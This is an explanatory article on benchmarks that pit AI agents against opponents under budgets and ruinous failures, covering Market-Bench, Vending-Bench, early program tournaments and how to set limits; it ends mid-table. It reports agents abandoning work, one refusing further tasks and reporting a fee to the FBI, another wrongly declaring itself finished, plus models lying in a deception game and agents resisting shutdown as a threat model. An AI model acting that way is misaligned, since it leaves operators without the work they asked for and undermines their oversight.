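# Benchmarks that test AI agents against opponents, under limited resources and with costly failures

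## What these benchmarks are and what they are for

Competitive benchmarks for AI agents test how well an AI system pursues a goal against opponents, with limited resources, when its mistakes have lasting effects. A recent example, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), gives each AI model one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, a war game in which two sides gather resources, build armies and fight. During that hour, the model can run practice games and read transcripts of them. Its program then plays six games against each of 61 other programs, and a game normally ends when one side has lost all its buildings. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied for first place.

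Such a test pits an agent against opponents, limits its resources and makes failure costly. *Opponents* are parties whose aims conflict with the agent's, and they can be scripts, models, programs or people. The designer limits resources with a *budget*, which is a hard limit on money, goods, turns, time or computation. The extreme case of costly failure is *ruin*, such as bankruptcy or elimination, from which a *run* (one complete play of the test) cannot recover. The scarce resource is time in StarSkirmish and money in Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business.

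The familiar kind of AI benchmark is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. A wrong answer to one question does not affect the next, so a model that gets 99% of 200 questions right scores 99%. If an agent must instead make 200 decisions in sequence, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, it reaches the end in only about 13% of runs. Fixed questions also don't adapt to the model, whereas an *optimising opponent* looks for weak points in the agent it faces and changes its play to exploit them. Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, values games as tests because they combine sequential decisions, reasoning under uncertainty and long-horizon planning with the presence of other players. Lanctot also points out that the results of a one-time game benchmark go stale when the models, the prompts or the game's code change.

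### The parts of a contest

In most of these tests, the *model* is a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. An *agent* is a model with tools and a goal, which acts over many steps without a person choosing each one. An ordinary program carries out each action the model chooses, returns the result and stores the history. In a long run, that history can outgrow the context window, and the agent then has to rely on notes or summaries of earlier steps.

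The *simulator* is the program that plays the world: it receives the agent's actions and returns their consequences. Nearly every contest of this kind has the same general form. There is a state, meaning everything that is true in the simulated world at a given moment. Each player sees some part of the state, chooses an action and collects a payoff, and the actions of all the players together, usually with some chance mixed in, produce the next state. For players 1 to *n*, in one line:

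*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ P(*s*ₜ, *a*¹ₜ, …, *a*ⁿₜ), *o*ⁱₜ = Oᵢ(*s*ₜ), *U*ᵢ = Σₜ *r*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*¹ₜ, …, *a*ⁿₜ)

Here *s* is the state, *a* is an action, *o*ⁱ is player *i*'s private observation, and *U*ᵢ is the sum of that player's payoffs *r*ᵢ over the run. The symbol ~ means the simulator draws the next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and everyone's actions. Hidden information is anything in the state that a player does not observe, such as a rival's bank balance.

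In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero, so one side can gain only what the other loses. A two-player StarCraft match is zero-sum. Business, diplomacy and most of ordinary life are mixed-motive, because the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual numbers, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

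A *best response* is the play that gives a player the highest score, given what the others are doing. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best response, since it scores 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. An *equilibrium* is a situation in which every player is making a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. In this game's equilibrium, both players defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

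When the game is repeated, no single strategy is best against every opponent. Suppose a player faces 200 rounds against tit for tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 204. A player who always cooperates earns 600. The best response is to cooperate for 199 rounds and defect in the last, when the program can no longer retaliate. This earns 602. Against a program that always defects, the best response is to defect in every round. A score in a contest therefore measures how well a player does against particular opponents.

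### Three things a designer may want to know

One aim is to measure how capable an agent is. This requires opponents that stay the same from one year's models to the next, identical starting conditions, and a *baseline*, which is a reference score such as that of a skilled person, a simple rule or an agent that does nothing. McPheeters sets the StarSkirmish scale so that Stardust, the best program written by humans, scores 100 and the weakest demonstration program scores 0.

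Finding out which of two agents is stronger doesn't require a fixed scale. The agents have to play each other, or the same set of opponents, enough times that luck has little effect on the result. The organiser can then turn wins and losses into a *rating*, a number for each agent's strength. StarSkirmish also has a rating, calculated with the Elo system used in chess. A rating only measures an agent's strength relative to the others in its field, so two players who split their games evenly get the same rating whether both are hopeless or both are excellent.

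The third interest is *conduct*, meaning how an agent behaves under pressure. To study it, the designer needs a full record of messages and actions, and a situation in which misbehaviour is advantageous but the agent can also act honestly. The second condition is easy to miss. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play many games of Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a secret evil team must avoid detection by the other players. The models could coordinate a conspiracy and bluff to defend it, which is a finding about capability. Because the rules assign some players to lie, their lies are no evidence that the same models would deceive a customer or a supplier without being asked to.

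### What the early tournaments taught

Contests between programs are much older than language models, and their organisers faced many of the same problems that builders of agent benchmarks face now.

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. He wanted to learn how to do well in a "partially competitive and partially cooperative environment" (Axelrod, 1980, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Each of the fourteen programs submitted played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random, and total points decided the ranking. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. It also won a second tournament with 63 programs, in which players didn't know how long a match would last and so couldn't plan to defect safely at the end. Many readers took the result as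 general advice on how to treat other people.

Later work suggests that tit for tat's victory depended heavily on the tournament's scoring and format. Tit for tat never outscores the program it is playing, because it defects only after the other side has. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) ranked the programs in the first tournament by pairings won instead of points, and tit for tat came last with none. They then used the original scores to replay the tournament as a group stage followed by a final, for all 756,756 ways of splitting the field into three groups of five. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the program that had originally come second won 30%.

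Luck also affected the result. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of the second tournament working and ran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats and an entry by Otto Borufsen about 31%, so a different random seed in 1980 could well have made another program famous. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% chance that a move would flip by accident, Borufsen's program finished ahead of tit for tat. When they enlarged the field to 272 programs, tit for tat fell out of the top sixteen, and most of the leading places went to strategies produced by automated training. The scoring rule, the format, the field and the random seed all affected who won, and readers can't tell which of them produced the result if a benchmark reports only one winner from one tournament.

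In Core War, which the columnist A. K. Dewdney introduced in 1984, two programs share a computer's memory and take turns executing one instruction each. A program that can no longer execute anything has lost, with no chance to recover. A program may copy itself, but the copies share a fixed budget of turns, so each of a thousand copies runs at a thousandth of the speed. The first tournament, in 1986, drew 31 entries. Dewdney's *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* explains that a complete round robin would have taken 465 battles (31 × 30 ÷ 2), more than there was time for, so the organisers split the field arbitrarily into two divisions. Dewdney's own entry won its division but failed to reach the last three. The winner, MICE, was eight instructions long and survived mainly by copying itself faster than its enemies could destroy it. The number of pairings in a round robin still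 grows with the square of the number of entrants, and each game now takes far more computation than a 1980s computer could do in two minutes. CodeClash has since adopted the idea of fighting programs, but has language models write them.

In the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game, which began in 2003, six trading programs run rival computer makers for 220 simulated days, and the one with the largest bank balance at the end wins. *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010) describes the rules. Each program starts with an empty bank account and must borrow to buy parts. It has 15 seconds to make each day's decisions, and it cannot see its rivals' stock, orders or costs. It pays a penalty for each day a delivery is late, customers cancel orders that are more than five days late, and parts left over at the end are worth nothing.

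In the first tournament, suppliers charged least when they had the most free capacity, so parts were cheapest on the opening day, at half the base price. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, who entered a program called Deep Maize, describe in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament* how entrants discovered this round by round. Buying heavily on the first day was attractive for each program whatever the others did. But when they all did it, they were stuck with parts before demand was clear, and they cut prices to get rid of the stock. The field was moving towards an equilibrium in which every program lost money.

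Deep Maize's designers disrupted it by changing their program before the second semifinal. The program now opened with an order for 85,000 units of each component from each supplier, 170 days' worth of capacity. The suppliers reserved capacity for the order and had little left to offer the programs next in line. Deep Maize then accepted only a small part of the goods. It finished second in the final. According to Estelle and colleagues, the manoeuvre raised profits for all the programs, including those it had blocked.

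Profit in 2003 partly measured skill at running a supply chain, but it also depended on who had noticed a pricing rule that people later regarded as a design flaw, and on which equilibrium the competing programs happened to be in. The organisers rewrote the rules. Collins and colleagues report that suppliers now hold back about half of their future capacity and give worse terms to programs that ask for quotes and then decline them. A new balance between supply and demand, in force from 2005, also stopped a crude strategy of keeping the factory busy from doing well. Competitors with a reason to look found these weaknesses, which the designers had not found by inspection.

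In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its *Cyber Grand Challenge*, a computer security contest between machines. Seven machines played capture the flag, an exercise in which each side looks for flaws in the same software, repairs its own copies and attacks those of the others. Humans could not intervene during the nearly twelve hours of play. DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem, by the company ForAllSecure, as the winner and invited it to play against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference, where it came last.

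*the only winning move* (2016), a post by an analyst, later examined the published scores. For each piece of software in each round, points depended on keeping it working, keeping it safe and proving flaws in it, up to a maximum of 400. A machine that did nothing would have scored 200, or 100 if a rival had a working attack. Over the 96 rounds, the post estimates, it would have scored 258,500 points, behind Mayhem's 270,042 and the runner-up's 262,036 but ahead of the other five machines, and would have won the third prize of $750,000. Mayhem had been idle for roughly the last 30 rounds. The estimate may be too high, because some attacks that failed against repaired software would have worked on untouched software. Still, many of the repairs evidently lost more points through lost service than they saved. The ranking alone did not show this, but a comparison with a do-nothing baseline does,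 and it adds only one column to a table.

### Why safety researchers wanted such tests

These benchmarks also interest people who worry about dangerous AI. An agent that tried to steal money at scale, or to keep running after its operators wanted it off, would face people trying to stop it. It would have to pay for computers, and one exposed step could end the attempt. A model may know every relevant fact and still be unable to do any of this, so its answers to a list of questions cannot show whether it would succeed.

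In late 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy offered between $300,000 and $3 million per project for benchmarks of language-model agents. It wanted early warning of agents that could replace people in major professions, steal or destroy billions of dollars, or greatly speed up research. It considered lists of questions unhelpful because they measured chatbots. It also had doubts about the games some researchers were already using to test agents, writing that "the connection between games and the real world is unclear and debatable." There is no accepted way to infer an effect on the economy from strength at chess, for example, so a sceptic and a believer could both take the same score as support for their views. Open Philanthropy still allowed games but held them to a higher bar, asking applicants to argue for their *construct validity*, which is how closely a measurement matches the thing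 it is supposed to measure.

The objection is a good one, but it matters more for some uses of a contest than others. Claiming only that one model writes better StarCraft programs than another requires no link to the real world. But to forecast from the same games that the model could run a company, one has to show strong *carry-over*, meaning that results in the simulator predict results in the real setting. The request also covered only capability, excluding projects on agents' values or on whether they refuse harmful orders. It stopped taking applications in July 2024.

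Open Philanthropy's examples of sufficiently consequential tasks included one proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI system has to make a million dollars. The task already involves competitors, a limited budget and the chance of losing it all, so a designer doesn't have to add them.

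## Setting the limits on money, goods, time and computation

The designer of a simulated economy has to add resource limits, and a limit that looks tight may not constrain any agent. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail economy in enough detail to check which of its limits matter.

### One step of the Market-Bench economy

Twenty language models run rival shops for six steps. At the start of each step, a supplier offers 1,000 units of goods: 400 units of commodities, 400 of standard goods, 150 of luxury goods and 50 of one prestige item. The reserve price, the lowest the supplier accepts, is 50 for commodities, 150 for standard goods, 800 for luxury goods and 2,000 for the prestige item.

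The agents buy stock by sealed bid, so none of them sees what the others are offering. For each good it wants, an agent names a quantity *q* and a price *p*, and it must be able to pay for all its bids together:

Σₓ *q*ᵢₓ · *p*ᵢₓ ≤ *F*ᵢ

Here *x* runs over the goods and *F*ᵢ is the money agent *i* holds. If the total is over the limit, the simulator rejects the bids and the agent gets no stock. Each step has two rounds of bidding. After the first round, agents learn whether they overspent. Only the final bids count.

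For each good, the simulator fills bids from the highest price down until the stock runs out. Suppose there are 200 units of a good and three agents bid for 120 units at 56, 100 units at 53 and 60 units at 51. The first agent gets all 120, the second gets the remaining 80 and the third gets nothing. Each winner pays the price it bid, which makes this a first-price auction.

Next, each agent sets its retail prices and writes a slogan of at most 25 words. Two hundred simulated buyers arrive, and each has a hidden description that marks it as thrifty, ethical, quality-minded or keen on hype. The agents have to infer these tastes from earlier sales. A buyer considers only 12 of the 20 sellers, and the slogans affect which ones. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, scores how well seller *i*'s slogan matches buyer *j*'s description.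 With the default settings, the seller's weight in the draw is

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(λⱼ · simᵢⱼ)

where sim is the match and λ is the buyer's sensitivity to slogans, from 0.2 for thrifty buyers to 0.9 for those keen on hype. The buyer then buys from the cheapest of its 12 sellers that has the good in stock. The published rule includes no price at which a buyer would walk away. Revenue goes into the agent's funds, unsold stock carries over at no cost, and an agent whose funds fall below zero is bankrupt.

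### Where the scarcity lies

Zheng and colleagues tie starting funds to the value of the goods:

*K* = α · (Σₓ *Q*ₓ · *P*ₓ) / *m*

*Q*ₓ is the quantity on offer, *P*ₓ is the reserve price and *m* is the number of agents. The multiplier α sets how scarce money is. At reserve prices, the goods are worth 400 × 50 + 400 × 150 + 150 × 800 + 50 × 2,000 = 300,000. With α = 1.5 and 20 agents, each agent starts with 1.5 × 300,000 / 20 = 22,500.

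Together the agents hold 450,000, enough to buy all 1,000 units at one and a half times the reserve prices. Customers want only 950 units, so there is enough stock overall, but each agent has to compete for its share at auction. An equal share would be 50 units, costing 15,000 at the reserve prices, which would leave each agent another 7,500 to outbid its rivals. An agent that loses the auction has nothing to sell, however good its prices and slogan.

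Zheng and colleagues ran only the default setting, but the arithmetic suggests what other starting funds would do.

| Starting funds per agent | Funds of all 20 agents | Multiple of the goods' reserve value | Share of the goods one agent can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,250 | 225,000 | 0.75 | 3.75% |
| 22,500 | 450,000 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 45,000 | 900,000 | 3 | 15% |

With half the money, the agents could not buy all the supplier's stock in the first step even at reserve prices, and goods worth at least 75,000 would stay unsold. Bidding wars would make sense only over the most profitable goods, so agents would mainly need to work out which goods earn the most per unit of money spent. With double the money, budgets would rarely limit the agents. They could bid up to three times the reserve price on average, and the main danger would be paying more for stock than they could earn back in the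 retail market.

The multiplier also rises during a run. The average profits of the 20 agents add up to about 119,000, so by the end they held money and stock worth about 569,000, or 1.9 times the value of one step's goods. To keep money equally tight throughout, designers would have to adjust the supply as agents grow richer.

### Why winners pay what they bid

One alternative is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Zheng and colleagues rejected it because the best policy would then be to bid one's true value. An agent that can resell one unit for 200 should bid 200, whatever it expects its rivals to bid. If the best rival bid is 170, the agent pays 170 and earns 30. A lower bid would not reduce the price and might lose the unit.

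In a first-price auction, an agent that values an item at 200 earns nothing by winning it with a bid of 200. It has to bid less, and how much less depends on the competition. If the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 150 and 200, a bid of 160 wins 20% of the time and earns 40, for an expected profit of 8. A bid of 190 wins 80% of the time but earns only 10, so its expected profit is also 8. The best bid is 175, with an expected profit of 12.5. If the best rival bid is instead between 170 and 200, the agent's best bid rises to 185, and a bid of 175 would win only one time in six.

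This argument applies most clearly when each bidder wants a single unit. When agents want many units and all winners pay the highest losing bid, an agent that wants 50 units may do better by asking for 40, because the smaller order can lower the price of every unit it buys. A second-price version of Market-Bench would therefore still have required some strategy, but first-price bidding creates a much more direct need to model opponents.

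### Results for twenty models

Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest average profit, 36,589, or about 1.6 times its starting funds. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104, OpenAI's o3 made 13,368 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 10,619. GPT-4o and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, each made about 7,600, and none of the other fourteen reached 3,500. The two Gemini models made just over half of all the profit. All twenty models date from 2024 and 2025, and Google has since reached Gemini 4, so the ranking is out of date.

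The reasons for the gaps are more lasting. Profit correlated strongly with the share of customer demand that an agent could meet from its stock (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the two orderings are identical), but only weakly with how well the slogans matched the buyers (0.16). Zheng and colleagues also found that the slogans quickly became similar, which they interpret as the models failing to find a niche.

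A simpler explanation is that slogans hardly mattered. The models' average match scores all lay between 0.639 and 0.691. Even for the buyers most sensitive to slogans, a difference of that size changes a seller's weight by only about 5%, since exp(0.9 × 0.052) ≈ 1.05. With 12 places for 20 sellers, this gives a seller little reason to write an original slogan.

Much of the shortage of stock came from how the agents bid and priced, on top of the scarcity that the designers had set. For 15 of the 20 models, more than nine in ten attempted purchases failed because the goods were out of stock. Yet the supplier had offered 1.8 million worth of goods at reserve prices. Dividing each model's profit by its profit margin gives total sales of roughly 1.1 million over the six steps, and the agents had paid a little under 1 million for the goods they sold. So nearly half of the goods, by value, either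 never left the supplier or sat unsold in some agent's stock.

### When a hard limit measures formatting

Qwen3 30B-A3B earned nothing because it failed to produce valid bids in any run, so its result also serves as a baseline for doing nothing. ERNIE 4.5 21B did trade and finished below that baseline, with a loss of 58. Qwen3 also scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on an index of how steady an agent's orders are, because the index counts never buying anything as steady ordering. Zheng and colleagues warn that such indices mean little unless readers also check how active the agent was.

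A bid can fail because the agent tried to spend too much or because its reply had a misplaced comma, and the penalty is the same. Qwen3's failed bids therefore don't show that it has no commercial judgment. Zheng and colleagues print an example of a first-round bid by Gemini 2.5 Pro that narrowly exceeds the spending limit. It asks for 110 units of each of two goods at 51, and 75 units of a third at 151. The total is 22,545, which is 45 over the limit. The agent could still correct this bid, but if it had been the final one, the shop would have been empty for the whole step.

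Running a shop includes keeping a total under a limit, so penalising overspending is reasonable. Penalties for malformed replies are harder to defend, because they can outweigh everything else in the result. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests models on Chinese chess, reports that Qwen 3.7 Max won more games than most models when it could see the board, yet lost 25.5% of its games through invalid or missing commands. Several weaker players almost never lost that way. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), about 65% of the games that ended early did so because the model kept giving unusable replies. Most of these replies contained no recognisable command, and illegal moves were less common.

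Benchmark designers choose how severely to penalize invalid replies. *MINDGAMES* (2026) distinguishes replies that the game engine cannot read from readable replies that break a rule, and its penalties vary by game. One illegal clue ends a game of Codenames, a word-guessing game. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, a player loses after two invalid replies in a row. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, invalid replies never cause an automatic loss.

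A limit on output tokens can also cause formatting failures. Market-Bench requires bids in JSON, a strict text format for data. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a check in which eleven models answered the same prompt under a cap of 1,500 output tokens, and eight returned invalid JSON because they hit the cap. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, all eleven answers were valid.

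Designers can separate these causes with little extra work. They can return the error message and allow one retry, publish the rate of invalid actions beside the score, and check whether a cap cut the reply short. If a model's profit jumps after a retry, the original score mostly measured formatting. Valid replies don't prove good judgment. Lei (2026) points out in *PrefBench* that a seller in a simulated negotiation can act validly and close many deals while still setting poor prices.

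### The agent's own budget

An agent uses real computation as well as simulated money. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the money an external budget, because the agent's actions use it up in the simulated world, and the computation an internal budget. A limit on the internal budget tests whether the agent can estimate how much more computation it will need, and models have been bad at this. Lin and colleagues replayed recorded runs and asked five models at every turn how much budget they still needed to finish. In all twenty pairings of a model with a task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that ended in failure, the models usually still predicted that success was possible after 60% of the budget had been used. Stopping a run as soon as the model rated the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, and lowered the success rate by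 only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent 5 million tokens, and many ran out. When the researchers stopped enforcing the limit, some agents did substantially better, but others still fell short. Another agent declared itself finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, because it had overlooked a warning that its view of a file was incomplete and concluded that the job had 49 items when it had millions.

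Processor time and memory can be scarce too. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench, in which jobs keep arriving on one computer with four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory. In its heavier version, an agent receives twenty jobs in the first hour and has four hours in all. The agent can exceed the memory limit, but any job it finishes after the first overrun scores zero. All five agents did 13 to 23 percentage points worse than when they handled the same jobs one at a time. As with the supplier's stock in Market-Bench, the processors were not the real bottleneck, since median processor use stayed below 30% while jobs were waiting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked through its jobs one by one and never started 48% of them.

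### Equal turns, equal tokens or equal cost

When agents compete, each should have the same resources, but the organiser has to decide what "the same" means.

Board games naturally give players equal turns, which fixes the number of decisions but not the amount of thinking behind each one. In 2026, in the chess games of Game Arena, the platform described in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* by Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, Grok 4.7 used about 30,000 tokens per turn and Claude Opus 5.5 about 1,500, but Opus 5.5 had the higher rating. Across all ten games, six of the 39 models had no rival that was both cheaper and stronger. Their adjusted cost per turn ranged from 0.13 cents for GPT-6 Luna to 27.74 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November 2026. Carbon cost nearly four times as much as second-placed Gemini 4 Argon, at 7.24 cents, and its lead of 63 rating points corresponds to an expected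 score of about 59% against Argon.

Giving every agent the same clock time rewards speed, which matters in a war game or a market. But an agent's speed depends partly on how busy its provider's servers are. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that their timings may be unrepresentative because providers limit request rates when many runs go on at once.

Equal token budgets are a less precise limit than they sound. In the simplest set-up, an agent rereads its whole history at every turn. If it writes 1,000 tokens in each of 100 turns, it produces 100,000 tokens but reads about 5 million. Lin and colleagues count only fresh tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count everything the model reads and writes, so the same budget would run out far sooner. Providers also count tokens differently,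 and a large model does more computation per token than a small one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found reported counts so unreliable that it compared systems by the tokens they were allowed rather than the tokens they used.

Money puts all these quantities on one scale. *TraceBench* (2026) gives the usual formula:

*C* = [(*T*prompt − *T*cached) · *p*in + *T*cached · *p*cached + *T*completion · *p*out] / 10⁶

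The *T*s are token counts and the *p*s are prices per million tokens. Cached tokens are text that the provider has already processed and charges less to reuse. Suppose fresh input costs $2 per million tokens, cached input $0.20 and output $10. If 4.9 million of the 5 million input tokens in the run above are cached, the run costs $0.20 + $0.98 + $1.00 = $2.18. Without caching, the same run costs $11.

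Prices also change. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a fixed sum would later have bought five times as many tokens. They also found that Claude Opus 4.1 offered the best accuracy for the tokens it used on three of eight benchmarks, but the best accuracy for the money on only one. Equal cost is therefore the right rule for choosing an agent to use today, but a poor one for tracking progress over several years unless the organiser freezes the prices.

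The choice of limit matters most when extra computation would still improve scores. McFadyen and colleagues converted limits on turns, time and tokens to one scale and raised them. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million tokens (about 250 turns) to 30 million added 0.3 points. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a small, fixed budget increasingly understates what new models can do.

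Models also differ in how much they gain from more reasoning. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's score stayed within 3.7 points across all settings. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores against computation and comparing models at matched budgets. In a contest, the result also depends on the opponent's budget, so the curve becomes a grid, with 25 combinations for each pair of agents if there are five budget levels.

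### How a time limit changed play in RuneBench

A time limit also influences which strategies are worth trying. RuneBench tests coding agents on RuneScape, an online game in which characters improve skills such as mining or cooking by practising them. The agent writes short programs that control a character. In an early version, Bittker's *rs-bench* gave agents 10 or 30 minutes to gain as much experience as possible in one skill. The game ran at eight times normal speed, so an agent lost eight minutes of play for each minute it spent reading or thinking.

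*RuneBench* explains that this "punished exploration". The winning strategies were often a simple grind with as few pauses as possible. In an invented example with a half-hour limit, one agent starts at once and earns 100 points a minute, for a total of 3,000. Another spends 20 minutes finding a better method and then earns 250 points a minute, for a total of 2,500. With an hour to play, the second agent would win by 10,000 to 6,000, although neither agent would be any more capable.

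The makers changed the score to the highest rate of experience gained in any 15-second window. In the example, the explorer now wins by 250 to 100 even in half an hour. Winning runs began to use many locations and methods as the character improved. The makers also tried shorter tasks, but these put models at a disadvantage if they read the documentation for many minutes before acting or generated text slowly. Bittker's *runebench* offers the tasks in 15- and 30-minute versions.

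One drawback of the new score is that a single good burst is enough, so an agent may benefit from hoarding materials and using them all at once. Mistakes also matter much less than under the old rule, because an agent can waste most of its time and still get the top score if it finds a fast method before the end.

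## Making failure costly and lasting

Early mistakes usually harm an agent's results much more in simulated businesses than in RuneBench. Money lost in the first week is unavailable for the rest of the run, and the run ends early if the agent loses too much.

### Lost points, setbacks and ruin

A lost point, such as a wrong answer on a list of questions, lowers the score and changes nothing else. Counting lost points measures how often an agent errs. A setback also makes later steps harder, but the agent can still recover, so it tests whether the agent notices and fixes problems. Ruin is permanent, so the risk of it tests whether an agent keeps enough in reserve to survive bad luck and its own mistakes.

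*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes all three kinds of failure in a simulated year of online trading. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four shops. For an agent with plenty of cash, overpaying a supplier by ¥100 is close to a lost point. Failing to ship an order within two days is a setback because the platform cancels the order and the shop's reputation falls, which reduces demand until the agent rebuilds that reputation by shipping other orders. The agent is ruined if its bank balance is negative on ten consecutive mornings.

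Customers' money takes nine days to reach the agent's account with the platform, and the agent then has to transfer it to the bank. An agent can therefore sell at a profit and still go bankrupt. The bank account was overdrawn at some point in 17 of the 90 runs, and 10 of those runs ended in bankruptcy. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn days, the platform account already held enough to cover the shortfall, so the agent only had to move the money. One run by Claude Opus 4.6 survived 15 overdrawn days because they were scattered over the year.

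*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has no such grace period. Agents run a software company for 500 simulated days, and the run ends the first time cash falls below zero. An agent therefore has to forecast its payments well enough to avoid ever overdrawing.

The damage from a setback also depends on when it happens. A loss of $250 takes half of a starting balance of $500 but only 2.5% of a later balance of $10,000. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this effect with a growing payroll, so a startup that falls behind has to catch up with rising costs.

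A benchmark can distinguish agents by whether they go broke only if some of them are in real danger of it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) first ran a trading test in which merchants started with $50,000 and had no running costs, and every agent survived. It then cut the starting money to $100 and charged $8 per period, plus $1 for each round of bargaining. Over 50 periods the fixed charge alone comes to $400, so an agent had to trade well to stay solvent. GPT-4o mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions.

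### The original Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, tested whether models could keep doing a simple job for a long time. The agent ran a vending machine business in which every step was easy. It found wholesalers, ordered drinks and snacks by email, stocked the machine, set prices and collected the cash. It started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the agent saw only the latest 30,000 and whatever it looked up in its notes. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

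Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, while a person who did the job once, for five hours, reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907 and also sold nothing in its worst run.

The failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent acted that morning as if the goods had arrived, although they could come later in the day. Its attempt to stock the machine then failed. Waiting a day would have solved the problem, but in Sonnet's shortest run the agent declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to do any more work. In the worst o3-mini run, the agent stopped using its tools correctly and typed out its intentions for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars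 when it still had about half of its starting money.

These agents failed because of how they responded to a setback. The lowest net worth at the end of any run was $157, so they still had money or stock when they stopped trading. Agents rarely recovered, but in one run Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, reread an old email hundreds of messages later, found that the goods had arrived, and resumed selling them.

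An agent could break down well before its memory was full, or keep working long after. Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day on which it stopped selling. Sonnet went on selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the two dates had a correlation of 0.167, though nine data points can't rule out a fairly strong link. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse than those with a smaller one.

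Backlund and Petersson also varied the financial pressure in runs with GPT-4o mini. Starting with $100 instead of $500 sharply reduced sales, because the agent had less time to find a supplier before its money ran out. With a $5 fee, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not help either, because the agent then tended to let days pass without trying to sell anything.

### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

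The models and the test in that paper are long out of date. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 starting balance and the $2 fee but runs for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten consecutive days. As of September 2026, the leading agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged a final balance of $15,515.

A year's fees come to $730. An agent that did nothing could pay them for 250 days, and the simulator would end its run on day 261. The fees are too small to threaten a competent business, but an agent has to earn a little over $200 to last the year.

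Andon Labs added several kinds of setback after running real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and then switch to another, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand expensive refunds at any time. An agent can guard against most of this by comparing quotes, holding spare stock, knowing a second supplier and keeping some cash. These precautions take effort or tie up money, so the agent has to decide how much protection is worthwhile.

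The score is now only the bank balance, so stock left in the machine on the last day is worth nothing, and the agent's instructions say this. In the best Sonnet run of 2025, the agent kept ordering new goods while older ones sat in storage, and it ended with no more than $500 in cash. Under the new rule it would have made no profit, although an agent with different instructions might have behaved differently.

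### How small risks add up over a year

If an agent has the same chance *h* of ruin every day, its chance of surviving *T* days is

*S*(*T*) = (1 − *h*)ᵀ

| Daily chance of ruin | Alive after 30 days | Alive after 100 days | Alive after 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
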